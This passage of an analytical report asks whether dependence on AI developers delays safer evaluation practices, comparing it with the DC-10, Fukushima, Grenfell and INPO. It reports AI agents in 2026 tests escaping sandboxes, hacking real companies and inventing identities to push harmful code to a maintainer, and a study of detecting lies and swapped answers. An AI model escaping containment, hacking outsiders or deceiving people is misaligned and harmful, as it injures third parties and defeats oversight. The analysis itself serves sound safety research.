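| Anthropic | Irregular, with Anthropic's instructions to the model | No, according to both companies | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Irregular | No | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | No | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular | No | 18 September |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Yes | 4 August |

The companies describe the cause differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Reuters, 2026), while Anthropic wrote of a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames a human oversight for one part of the problem, the choice of a fictional company name that turned out to match a real web address. But a source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said the environments had internet access to make them realistic, and the companies had not fully agreed on procedures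 and safeguards. The source is anonymous, but the account fits Irregular's promise to document each test's set-up and agree on it with customers. It would also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI models were told they had no internet access when they did.

Irregular depends on developers more directly than METR or AISI does, because developers are its customers. But it is hard to see how that dependence could have made Irregular slow to isolate its tests. No developer benefits when its model breaks into a stranger's computers, and Anthropic had to halt all its cyber tests. Under the incentive model, careful isolation would have protected Irregular's future income.

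Deadlines are a more plausible link. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations. Anthropic thinks checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner, but both take time. The incidents were also hard to spot, since they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Still, nobody has shown that Irregular skipped a check to meet a customer's deadline.

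Dependence may have had more effect on disclosure. Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". When The Record covered the report in August, Google had not yet commented publicly on its own case, which dated from May. Irregular had told Google in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, and Google confirmed the case only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few leading developers with no such lapse on record. Google told the Journal that the hacks had harmed nobody and that its model had stopped each time it realized the systems were real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and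 hacked three companies*.

Irregular may not have considered Google's case relevant, or it may have let Google decide whether to disclose it, as security companies normally do with clients. In July it warned the developers involved, so its public silence probably didn't make their later tests less safe. But outsiders had to judge how widespread the problem was without knowing about one of the four developers.

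### The British case

AISI's experience matters most here because no developer pays it. It needs developers' cooperation to see unreleased models, but developers would hardly have withdrawn it just because AISI kept their models off the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

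Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of 35 runs. Agents misbehaved far more often here than in Anthropic's review, but the rates are not comparable because all of AISI's runs used open internet access and a difficult task. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task.

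AISI says it allowed the open connection because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Lack of money or skill explains little, because AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Its own guidelines also recommended tailoring the isolation to the test.

The misjudgment looks worse because the runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic had stopped its cyber tests. AISI ended them on 28 July, within an hour of a security alert. If OpenAI's disclosure gave evaluators good reason to restrict internet access, AISI was seven days late. The delay could fairly be counted as longer, since models' hacking skills had been improving for months. It could also be counted as zero, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment, a different failure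 from misusing a connection the evaluator provided, and Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July.

An outlook shared by evaluators and developers could have played some part. AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in the field, and evaluators and developers' staff learn such habits from each other. But developers don't necessarily benefit from the habits they share, and this one embarrassed two of them.

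Evaluators changed their practices quickly once they knew of the problem. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it and outside testers agree on a test's scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions.

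It is less clear who will set the standard for everyone else. Irregular is writing a white paper on safe testing, and OpenAI plans to take part. A testing company and one of its customers will therefore be describing good practice in an area where both recently failed, although they also know more than most about what went wrong. A critic quoted by The Record complained of Irregular's report that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". After Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026), the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company and called for federal standards for testing and containment, with duties to disclose incidents.

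### Longer testing

More time before release helps an evaluator find rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, about the highest rate that fits Irregular's estimate. An evaluator has a 26 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 runs, and a 95 percent chance in 30,000. An evaluator with enough computing power could do all these runs in parallel, but people would still have to read the suspicious ones. Irregular says existing monitoring tools also flag most of the legitimate hacking in a cyber test as suspicious.

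Evaluators have complained about short tests since at least April 2025, when METR published its assessment of OpenAI's o3. METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple software to let it act, and that it expected the model to perform better with more effort to elicit its abilities. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still reported testing windows of weeks or days. Irregular's 48 to 72 hours is at the short end of that range.

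More days at OpenAI would not have removed two other limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and the outside researchers could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

In other cases, an outsider can't tell whether time was the problem. In autumn 2026, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but not whether it follows its intended goals. Anthropic was able to review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR may have lacked the time to examine the model's goals, or it may have thought the question about AI research was more urgent.

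Evaluators have found ways to work outside the short testing windows before a model's release, but those windows have not become longer. METR's assessment of four companies in spring 2026 was not tied to any one model's release date, and neither is the employee-level access that Anthropic gave it in October. Testing windows probably remain short because developers set the dates, which makes this a direct effect of dependence. An evaluator that accepts five days because the alternative is none may be making the best choice it has. METR did tell readers that its work on o3 was incomplete.

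A lack of staff could also explain the short tests. METR assessed several Chinese models in 2025 without their developers' involvement, so no release date limited that work. If METR spent much longer on those models than on comparable American ones, developers' deadlines are probably the reason its other tests are short. If it spent about the same time on both, it may not have enough staff to run longer tests even without a deadline.

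Irregular, an evaluator that developers pay, says in a blog post that it intends to introduce new checks "while meeting the constraints of the testing process". This suggests that it will fit them into the existing schedule instead of asking for more time. The evidence about such evaluators is weak, since a company may negotiate harder in private than in public.

### Deeper access to models

In 2024 Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators with only black-box access will miss important problems. A later experiment, in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, gave the argument some support. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

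Neither work established how much access is enough, or whether an evaluator could make up for missing access in some other way. Goyal and colleagues measured this in November 2026 for three tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as the evaluator and varied three things:

- access, from the model's answer alone, through the probabilities behind it, to the activity in its inner layers;
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts;
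- computing power, measured by the size of the network doing the evaluating.

They ran every combination 64 times. Because they controlled the models being tested, they knew the right answers and could score the evaluator.

The evaluator's first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to detect a developer that cheats by reporting the model's response to a different query. Goyal and colleagues used small models built for the purpose in these two tasks, and four large language models with up to 72 billion parameters in the third task, lie detection.

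They scored the two detection tasks by how often the evaluator would rank a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Average error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the evaluator's network is large enough | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
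| Swapped answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Some help up to about 100 queries, but none if the evaluator sees only answers | Little |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one inner layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Score rises by 0.17 without inner layers, by 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

For fairness, then, an evaluator can largely replace access to the model with data. The gap is a property of the model's answers, so anyone who collects enough of them can estimate it. A developer's refusal to open up its model is therefore a poor reason to postpone a fairness audit.

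If a developer replaces one plausible answer with another, nothing in the answer reveals the swap, and the evaluator does no better than guessing however many queries it makes. The evaluator needs deeper access to detect the swap, and can't do so if the developer refuses that access.

Lie detection falls in between. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the inner layers, the evaluator scored 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one inner layer, it scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. The tradeoff also differs between models. For one of the four, Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

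These results partly support developers who resist giving evaluators full access. An evaluator that wants to detect lies might get most of the benefit from the activity of the layer nearest the output, which a developer could share without handing over the weights. Goyal and colleagues hope that knowing how much each level of access helps will give evaluators and developers a basis for negotiation.

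The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie it fell to about 0.5 for two models, no better than guessing, and more access sometimes lowered it further. This is probably because detectors with more access learn details of their training examples that other lies don't share. The limit is serious because evaluators worry most about deception that nobody has thought of. The study gives good evidence that deeper access can help, but not that it will help with unfamiliar lies.

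None of its three tasks concerns hacking or biological weapons. AI evaluators spend much of their time on these dangers, and to assess them they need to know what a model could do after further training. Goyal and colleagues also acknowledge that someone with a better method could get more out of the same access.

Evaluators have gained deeper access slowly and unevenly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that current practice still peaked at the lowest of their four assurance levels, where auditors work mostly from the outside. METR saw the raw reasoning of four companies' models that spring and received employee-level access at one of the companies in October, more than two years after Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access.

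Developers' reluctance explains most of this gap. Avoiding scrutiny is not their only reason, since researchers have shown that even ordinary query access can reveal a model's characteristics and parts of its training data. Scientific uncertainty also contributed. In 2025, evaluators could not have given developers an answer backed by good measurements about exactly what they needed and why less would not be enough. An evaluator that asked for deeper access and did not get it does not count as a late adopter.

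### Trials with people

A trial with human participants can measure whether a beginner who follows a model's advice would succeed in a laboratory. Written tests can't, because they measure only how well the model answers biology questions, and people also fail in the laboratory because they lack practice. But a trial takes laboratory space, supervisors, and a large part of each participant's time.

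Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026, with 153 novices. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of those with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it. Too few participants succeeded to tell whether AI helps beginners. The percentages represent about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters to nearly tripling it.

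A more informative trial would be much larger. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, for a total more than four times that of Hong and colleagues' trial. An easier set of tasks would need fewer people, because more participants would succeed, but it would be weaker evidence of whether a beginner could do the hard parts.

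The need for such trials was clear by January 2024, when OpenAI published a study in which 100 participants wrote answers to questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. OpenAI acknowledged that having information is not the same as being able to carry out the work. The first results from a large laboratory trial came two years later, although the researchers needed part of that time to prepare and run it. The trial used models from mid-2025, which developers had already begun to replace when the results came out.

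Dependence on developers is a weak explanation for the delay. Researchers can run a trial with any model on sale, and a developer that objects can do little to stop them. They do need the developer's help to remove the safeguards that stop a public model from answering dangerous questions. The money, staff and time a trial requires explain the delay better. OpenAI's early trial suggests that developers can speed up adoption, since they have the money and the models and may want to know the results.

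### Long tasks with measured human times

METR is best known for measuring AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To calculate this, METR needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person. It can pay skilled people to do the task and time them, or estimate the time.

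In January 2026 METR had measured how long people take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the other 26. If METR believes that a task takes 16 hours but skilled people need only 10, it will overstate the time horizon of every model that completes the task. The error matters most for the strongest models, because long tasks distinguish them from the rest.

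METR doesn't need any developer's agreement to make these measurements, since it can hire people to do its tasks without telling any AI company. Developers also have no obvious reason to prefer estimates that might make their models look either more or less dangerous than they are.

Lack of money alone is unlikely to delay this practice for long, because the payments to participants are modest. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of the 26 tasks, and each attempt took 16 hours on average at $150 an hour, the payments would total 26 × 3 × 16 × $150, or about $187,000. Donors had committed $71 million to METR by August, roughly 380 times as much. METR did not have those commitments in January, and the full cost would also include failed attempts and METR's own staff.

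Skilled people are harder to find. For a task that takes an expert two days, METR must find someone who knows the subject and is free and willing to spend that long on a test. Some will give up, which shows only that the task takes longer than they were prepared to work. METR's staff must also write the instructions, check the results and answer questions, and AI companies compete with METR to hire people who can do this work.

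METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, so it had known for at least ten months that it needed measured times. As models improved during those months, METR had to add longer tasks, which increased the number of measurements it lacked. An evaluator can fall behind in this way even if it works steadily.

### Do practices that need consent lag more?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates money from dependence by distinguishing a capacity gap, which more resources can close, from a control gap, in which someone else decides what the evaluator may test, how, and for how long. For example, in a 2025 joint test by government institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data, but nothing in the published record shows them running the models. More money would close the control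 gap for Kenya's institute only if the institute also gained a say over the models and the method.

The two gaps can overlap. An evaluator that cannot afford computing power may accept free credits from a developer, which the developer can later withdraw. Adan and colleagues therefore count a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's credits as only partly so. In the twelve African projects they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure had at most partial independence.

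Evaluators seem to have adopted long tasks and trials with people late mainly because they lacked the capacity, while deeper access seems to have come late because they didn't control it. Longer testing may have been delayed for both reasons. Neither reason explains AISI's open connection, since AISI had the means and the freedom to restrict it.

| Practice | Main cost | What the cheaper practice misses | Need known | Adopted | Best explanation of the gap |
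|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environments | Less realism, more set-up work | Nothing about the model, but it puts outsiders at risk | Before 2026, and urgent by late July | Tighter controls from late July 2026 | Misjudgment at AISI, error and poor coordination at Irregular |
| Longer testing before release | A later release, more staff time | Rare behaviour, the full extent of a model's abilities | April 2025 at the latest | Not in general | Developers set the dates; lack of staff may contribute |
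| Deeper access | Risk to trade secrets and security | Swapped answers, some lies | 2024 | In part, from spring 2026 | Developers' reluctance, uncertainty about how much is needed |
| Trials with people | Laboratories, supervisors, participants | Whether beginners can use what a model tells them | January 2024 | One large laboratory trial, February 2026 | Money, staff and time |
| Measured times for long tasks | Experts' time | Errors in estimated times | March 2025 | 5 of 31 tasks by January 2026 | Shortage of skilled people |

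If dependence matters, evaluators should have been slowest to adopt the two practices that need a developer's consent, deeper access and longer testing, after the need for them was known. Evaluators waited about two years to get even part of the access they wanted, and longer testing has been overdue for at least a year and a half. Isolation needs no consent, and evaluators tightened it within days of discovering their own incidents, which also fits the prediction. But two other practices that needed no consent were slow as well. The laboratory trial took about two years, and METR still lacked most of its measured times after ten months.

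These gaps include time when evaluators lacked the means to adopt the practices, so they are not strictly delays. They also depend heavily on the starting date chosen. If the case for deeper access became convincing only in November 2026, when Goyal and colleagues measured the value of such access, then evaluators got some of it early.

Even if the two practices that need developers' consent had been the slowest to be adopted, that would have been weak evidence that dependence caused the delay. Five practices make ten possible pairs, so this result would occur one time in ten if consent made no difference. The five are also not a random sample, because they were included for being adopted late, and several involve METR. The practices that need consent are also the ones that threaten trade secrets and release dates, so developers would have resisted them even if evaluators had needed nothing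 else from developers.

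## What do delays in other industries show?

AI testing has a short record, and outsiders know most of it only from what developers and evaluators choose to disclose. After fatal accidents in older industries, official investigators could demand documents and question witnesses, so they could sometimes establish what an evaluator or regulator had planned before a company objected.

### The DC-10 cargo door

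McDonnell Douglas built the DC-10, a wide-body airliner, with cargo doors that opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against the latches in flight. After closing a door electrically, a ground worker pulled down a handle that slid lockpins behind the latches and shut a small vent door. If the latches had not closed fully, the handle was supposed to jam and leave the vent door open, so that the aircraft could not build up pressure.

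On 12 June 1972 a worker in Detroit could not close a door handle on an American Airlines DC-10, so he forced it shut with his knee. The door blew off at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables running through its beams, but the crew landed safely and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot order changes. Its report, *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973), described the cause. About 120 pounds of force could close the handle with the locking pins out of place, and the bent mechanism could then switch off the cockpit warning light.

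On 6 July 1972 the NTSB asked the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to require a lock whose handle could not physically close unless the pins were in place. It also asked the FAA to require vents between the cabin and the cargo hold, so that losing a door would not make the floor collapse.

A partial fix for the door was cheap. In *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972), issued three days earlier, McDonnell Douglas offered airlines a plate and some adjustments that made the handle harder to force. The work took 10.7 hours of labour per aircraft, and the parts were free for airlines that ordered within 90 days. The 39 aircraft that needed the full change would have taken about 417 hours in total, or about ten weeks for one mechanic. The vents would probably have cost far more.

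A binding order would also have hurt McDonnell Douglas commercially. It was competing with Boeing and Lockheed for a market that many people thought too small for three wide-body models, and *DC-10 Case* points out that an order would have helped Lockheed by drawing attention to the problem. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) recounts how Dan Applegate, an engineer at the fuselage subcontractor Convair, warned his managers in a memo that the doors could come open again. Convair did not pass the warning on, partly because it feared having to pay for a redesign.

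The FAA needed little from McDonnell Douglas. It took no fees from the company for this work and could issue an airworthiness directive, an order with the force of law. But it relied on the company's engineers to design the fix, and the law required it to promote aviation as well as keep it safe.

The delay ran as follows.

- 1970: A cargo door blew off during certification tests, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and the FAA ordered a correction.
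- 30 May 1972: McDonnell Douglas recommended heavier wiring for the latches after three airlines reported failures. American Airlines had not installed it when its door blew off two weeks later.
- Late June 1972: The FAA's western office was preparing a directive. The head of the FAA, John Shaffer, then agreed with the president of the company's Douglas division that McDonnell Douglas would handle the matter through voluntary bulletins.
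- 7 July 1972: Shaffer told the NTSB that airlines would make two modifications within 300 flying hours. The new plate was not one of them. He also doubted that complete venting was feasible.
- Early 1973: Eight months after the bulletin, several aircraft still lacked the modification, according to congressional records cited in Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*.
- 25 October 1973: McDonnell Douglas published a bulletin for a redesigned "closed loop" lock.
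- 3 March 1974: A Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, severed control cables, and all 346 people on board died.

Three days later, the FAA issued its first binding order on the door. In a letter of 22 March, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), the NTSB objected that the order did not achieve what the board had asked for in 1972, and said that the closed-loop lock would. The FAA made that lock mandatory the same day, and by 1 April Aviation Week (1974) reported that the work had begun. In 1975, the FAA amended the order for the fourth time (*Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes*, 1975).

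The FAA required the plate 20 months after the practice was known, justified and affordable. By the same measure, the delay for the closed-loop lock was only five months, because no finished design existed before October 1973. The five-month figure is too lenient, because the design was missing partly because the FAA had left the fix to the company. A directive in 1972 might have made the company design the better lock sooner.

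The case is unusually good evidence of industry influence because the FAA had already written its directive when McDonnell Douglas approached it. According to the FAA's own account of the crash, the company proposed the bulletins as an alternative and the agency agreed, which was unprecedented for such an urgent and serious problem.

It is weaker evidence that dependence was the reason, since the FAA could have issued the directive without the company's consent. The duty to promote aviation is a more likely motive, and Shaffer may also have misjudged the danger. He later said that a bulletin worked as well as a directive. The US State Department's *Civair* (1974), a cable from the embassy in Ankara, similarly reports that two FAA officials told the Turkish government a month after the crash that the voluntary procedure had seemed adequate, although in retrospect the changes should have been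 compulsory. Using a voluntary procedure was also fairly normal. Time reported that, according to the NTSB, only about half of the design changes the NTSB recommended ever became directives.

A directive might not have saved the Turkish aircraft, either. McDonnell Douglas' records wrongly showed that it had installed the plate before delivery, so an inspector checking the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. Someone had also adjusted the lockpins incorrectly, and the worker who closed the door in Paris noticed nothing unusual. The FAA has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is reasonable if the directive had required only the plate. A directive that required what the NTSB wanted would have been more likely to save the aircraft.

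The crash led to stronger floors on all wide-body aircraft, but the FAA did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989. In February of that year, a United Airlines Boeing 747 lost a cargo door near Hawaii and nine passengers died. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, investigators partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after a door opened on a Pan Am 747 in 1987. After this near miss, the FAA had again waited until people died.

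The FAA relies on aircraft manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that this delegation had contributed to the FAA's failure to catch the flaws behind two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

### Japan's nuclear regulators before Fukushima

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the cooling pumps need electricity. Safer practice at the Fukushima Daiichi plant would have meant strengthening the buildings and pipes against earthquakes, protecting the electrical equipment from a tsunami higher than the site, and preparing for a long loss of all power.

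The operator, TEPCO, would have had to pay for the construction work and possibly for shutdowns during it. It also worried that admitting older plants needed improvement might help residents who were suing to close them. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) attributes TEPCO's resistance to new rules to these two concerns.

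The regulators needed the operators' expertise. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and few of its officials were as expert as TEPCO's engineers. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote many of the guidelines. The parliamentary investigators concluded that the regulators' lack of expertise had led to capture and delayed rules, and that the regulators had left too much to voluntary action by the operators. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the investigators held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture".

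Protection against long power failures was delayed the longest. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants did not need to plan for one, and asked the operators to write the justification. The regulator depended on the companies even to explain why it was not regulating them. The investigators obtained the evidence of this only after using their legal power to demand documents.

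In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO's final report was due in June 2009, but the company privately moved the date to January 2016. When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, TEPCO had not reinforced the three oldest reactors, and NISA had not made it do so.

By 2006 TEPCO and NISA also knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible, while the main buildings stood at 10 metres. The company asked a civil engineering society to study the question and took no protective measures in the meantime. NISA learned of the figure only days before the accident. Counted from 2006, the delay on tsunami protection lasted about five years, until a wave of roughly the calculated height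 flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator outside the economy ministry, which could apply new standards to old plants.

Scientific doubt explains some of the delay. The 15.7-metre figure came from a contested estimate of where large earthquakes could occur, and a company can reasonably ask experts to check such an estimate before it builds a sea wall. But TEPCO could have waterproofed rooms and placed spare generators on higher ground while the experts worked. These measures would have cost much less than a sea wall and would have helped against other floods too.

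As with the DC-10, people disagree about whether a stricter regulator would have prevented the Fukushima disaster. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held, with one judge dissenting, that the state was not liable. The real tsunami was larger than the predicted one and came from a different direction, so the majority thought a sea wall based on the prediction would probably have failed. The ruling was about cause and compensation, and it does not contradict the finding that NISA let TEPCO decide how quickly to act.

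### The Building Research Establishment and Grenfell Tower

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) in England, which tests how building materials burn, resembles a commercial AI evaluator more closely than the FAA or NISA does. The most informative way to test a tower's outer wall is to build a section several storeys high, light a fire at the bottom and report exactly what the wall contained. Tests on small samples cost less but may not show how the parts burn together.

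A full test costs the manufacturer money, and if the product fails, the manufacturer may be unable to sell it for tall buildings. To test rigorously, BRE had to spend enough staff time to check that the wall matched its description, and risk losing a disappointed customer.

BRE was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997. It then needed fees from manufacturers, who also supplied the materials and arranged for workers to build the test walls. The results were confidential to the customer, so BRE was not free to warn the public when a product failed.

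The Grenfell Tower Inquiry traced the problems with outer walls to a 1991 fire in a tower block near Liverpool. In July 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran a large fire test for the government on aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, and they burned violently. The government kept the result confidential and did not tighten its guidance. In 2014 the insulation manufacturer Celotex failed a large fire test, then passed a second one at BRE with fire-resisting boards added at critical points in the wall, which BRE's report did not mention. On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in London, which had both polyethylene-core panels and Celotex's insulation, and killed 72 people. England banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall residential buildings in December 2018, more than 17 years after the government's test.

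The inquiry's final report (2024) gives three explanations that are easy to run together.

It found that BRE had sometimes put pleasing its customers and keeping its position in the industry ahead of rigour and public safety, and it called BRE complicit in Celotex's second test. These findings are the best evidence in any of these cases that fees can corrupt testing. The failure was more than a delay, because describing the wall completely required no new method.

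The inquiry criticised BRE's competence, citing poor practices, weak supervision, bad reporting and a lack of scientific rigour in its work on outer walls from 1991 onwards. BRE was still a public laboratory for the first six of those years. The criticism also covers its investigations of real fires, which the government paid for. Manufacturers' fees cannot explain the failings in either case, so BRE would probably have done some bad work even with public funding.

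The inquiry criticized the government at least as severely. By 2016 the responsible department knew these panels were dangerous but did not act. According to the inquiry, the department was so keen on deregulation that it delayed or ignored even matters of life and death. It did not need the manufacturers' permission to publish a test it had paid for. The polyethylene panels were also the main reason the fire spread so fast, and the insulation contributed less. So the longest and probably most harmful delay was more a political failure than a consequence of BRE's business model.

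### An industry-funded body that pressed for costly improvements

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Before the accident, operators had no reliable way to learn from each other's mistakes. In 1977, a valve had stuck open at another plant of similar design, and the staff had misread the situation much as the Three Mile Island staff later did. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned about it, but the warning never reached the people running Three Mile Island.

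INPO asked its members to do more than the law required. Teams visited each plant for about two weeks, watched the staff at work, and compared what they saw with the industry's best practice. INPO also accredited training programmes and analysed mishaps for all members. Its members funded it and lent it many of its inspectors. They also had to pay for what the inspectors asked for, such as more training, better maintenance and control-room simulators.

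The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was, by the usual measures, one of the most dependent overseers. It relied on plant operators for money, staff, access and information, and it could not fine anyone or close a plant. But the political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged that it had greatly improved safety.

His main explanation, reflected in his title, is that operators believed another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States, so each had reason to worry about the worst-run plant. The law added a financial reason by requiring every reactor owner in the country to contribute if an accident caused more damage than the plant's own insurance covered. An operator that spent money to satisfy INPO was protecting itself, and it also wanted INPO to be strict with everyone else.

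INPO turned this shared interest into pressure on individual chief executives. It graded every plant and announced the grades at the chief executives' private annual meeting. The industry's insurance company required INPO membership and used the grades in setting premiums, so a bad grade could be expensive as well as embarrassing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut a plant down reinforced both pressures.

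The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the plant's owner promised improvements that did not come. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harshly critical letter, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO had found the problem early, though its dependence on the industry might have prevented that, but it could not get the problem fixed until a regulator with legal powers acted. INPO also kept its findings private, so they would have been of little use to people living near the plant.

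INPO says this secrecy helps plant staff speak more openly, because their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Critics reply that the public cannot tell whether INPO is as strict as it claims. In the 1980s an advocacy group sued for INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

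It is also hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Many of INPO's improvements also paid for themselves, since a plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly sells more electricity. Although they were expensive at first, over time they cost plants less than longer testing might cost an AI developer.

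### Comparing the four overseers

| | FAA (DC-10) | Japan's regulators | BRE | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to require changes | Full | Partial, and little used | None | None |
| Money from the firms it checked | None for this decision | No direct fees | From each customer separately | From all members together |
| Reliance on firms' knowledge | For the design of the fix | Heavy | For materials and test walls | Heavy, with borrowed inspectors |
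| Effect of a firm's accident on its rivals | They might gain sales | Damage to the whole industry | They might gain sales | Damage to the whole industry, and a share of the bill |
| Firms' attitude to strict oversight | Opposed a directive | Resisted together | Some manipulated tests | Mostly supported it |

Whether firms gained from strict oversight fits the difference between fast and slow overseers better than industry funding or reliance on firms for knowledge. An American nuclear operator gained when INPO was strict with other operators, whereas McDonnell Douglas gained nothing from an FAA directive and Celotex gained nothing from an honest test report. INPO acted quickly although industry funded it entirely, while the FAA and Japan's regulators delayed without needing industry money. All four overseers, fast and slow alike, relied on firms for knowledge.

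Shared danger alone was not enough in Japan. Every nuclear plant there stopped for a time after Fukushima, so operators depended on each other's safety, as they did in the United States. In 2005 they had created the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, a body similar to INPO, but they cooperated mainly to resist regulation. This may be because, unlike the United States, Japan had not had a meltdown before 2011 and had no strict regulator backing the institute. With so few cases, other differences could matter just as much.

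### The trouble with learning from disasters

In all four cases, the change came after an accident. They don't show that dependent overseers generally wait for one, because these cases are famous for their accidents. If an overseer that depended on a company ordered an expensive change in time to prevent an accident, there would have been no inquiry to bring the case to attention.

Suppose overseers receive 1,000 serious warnings. In 900 cases the overseer depends on the firm, as most do in technical industries, and in 100 it does not. Suppose also that dependence has no effect, so both kinds of overseer respond late one time in ten. Dependent overseers would then respond late 90 times and independent ones 10 times. If one late response in 30 leads to disaster, there would be on average three disasters under dependent overseers and about 0.3 under independent ones. Anyone who studied the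 three disasters would find dependence in every case and might blame it, even though it had no effect in this example.

Investigators also judge warnings in hindsight. An agency like the FAA receives many warnings, and it is easier to see which one mattered after a crash. In June 1972 the cargo door was one of many problems, although surely one of the most urgent, because a door had just blown off an aircraft carrying passengers.

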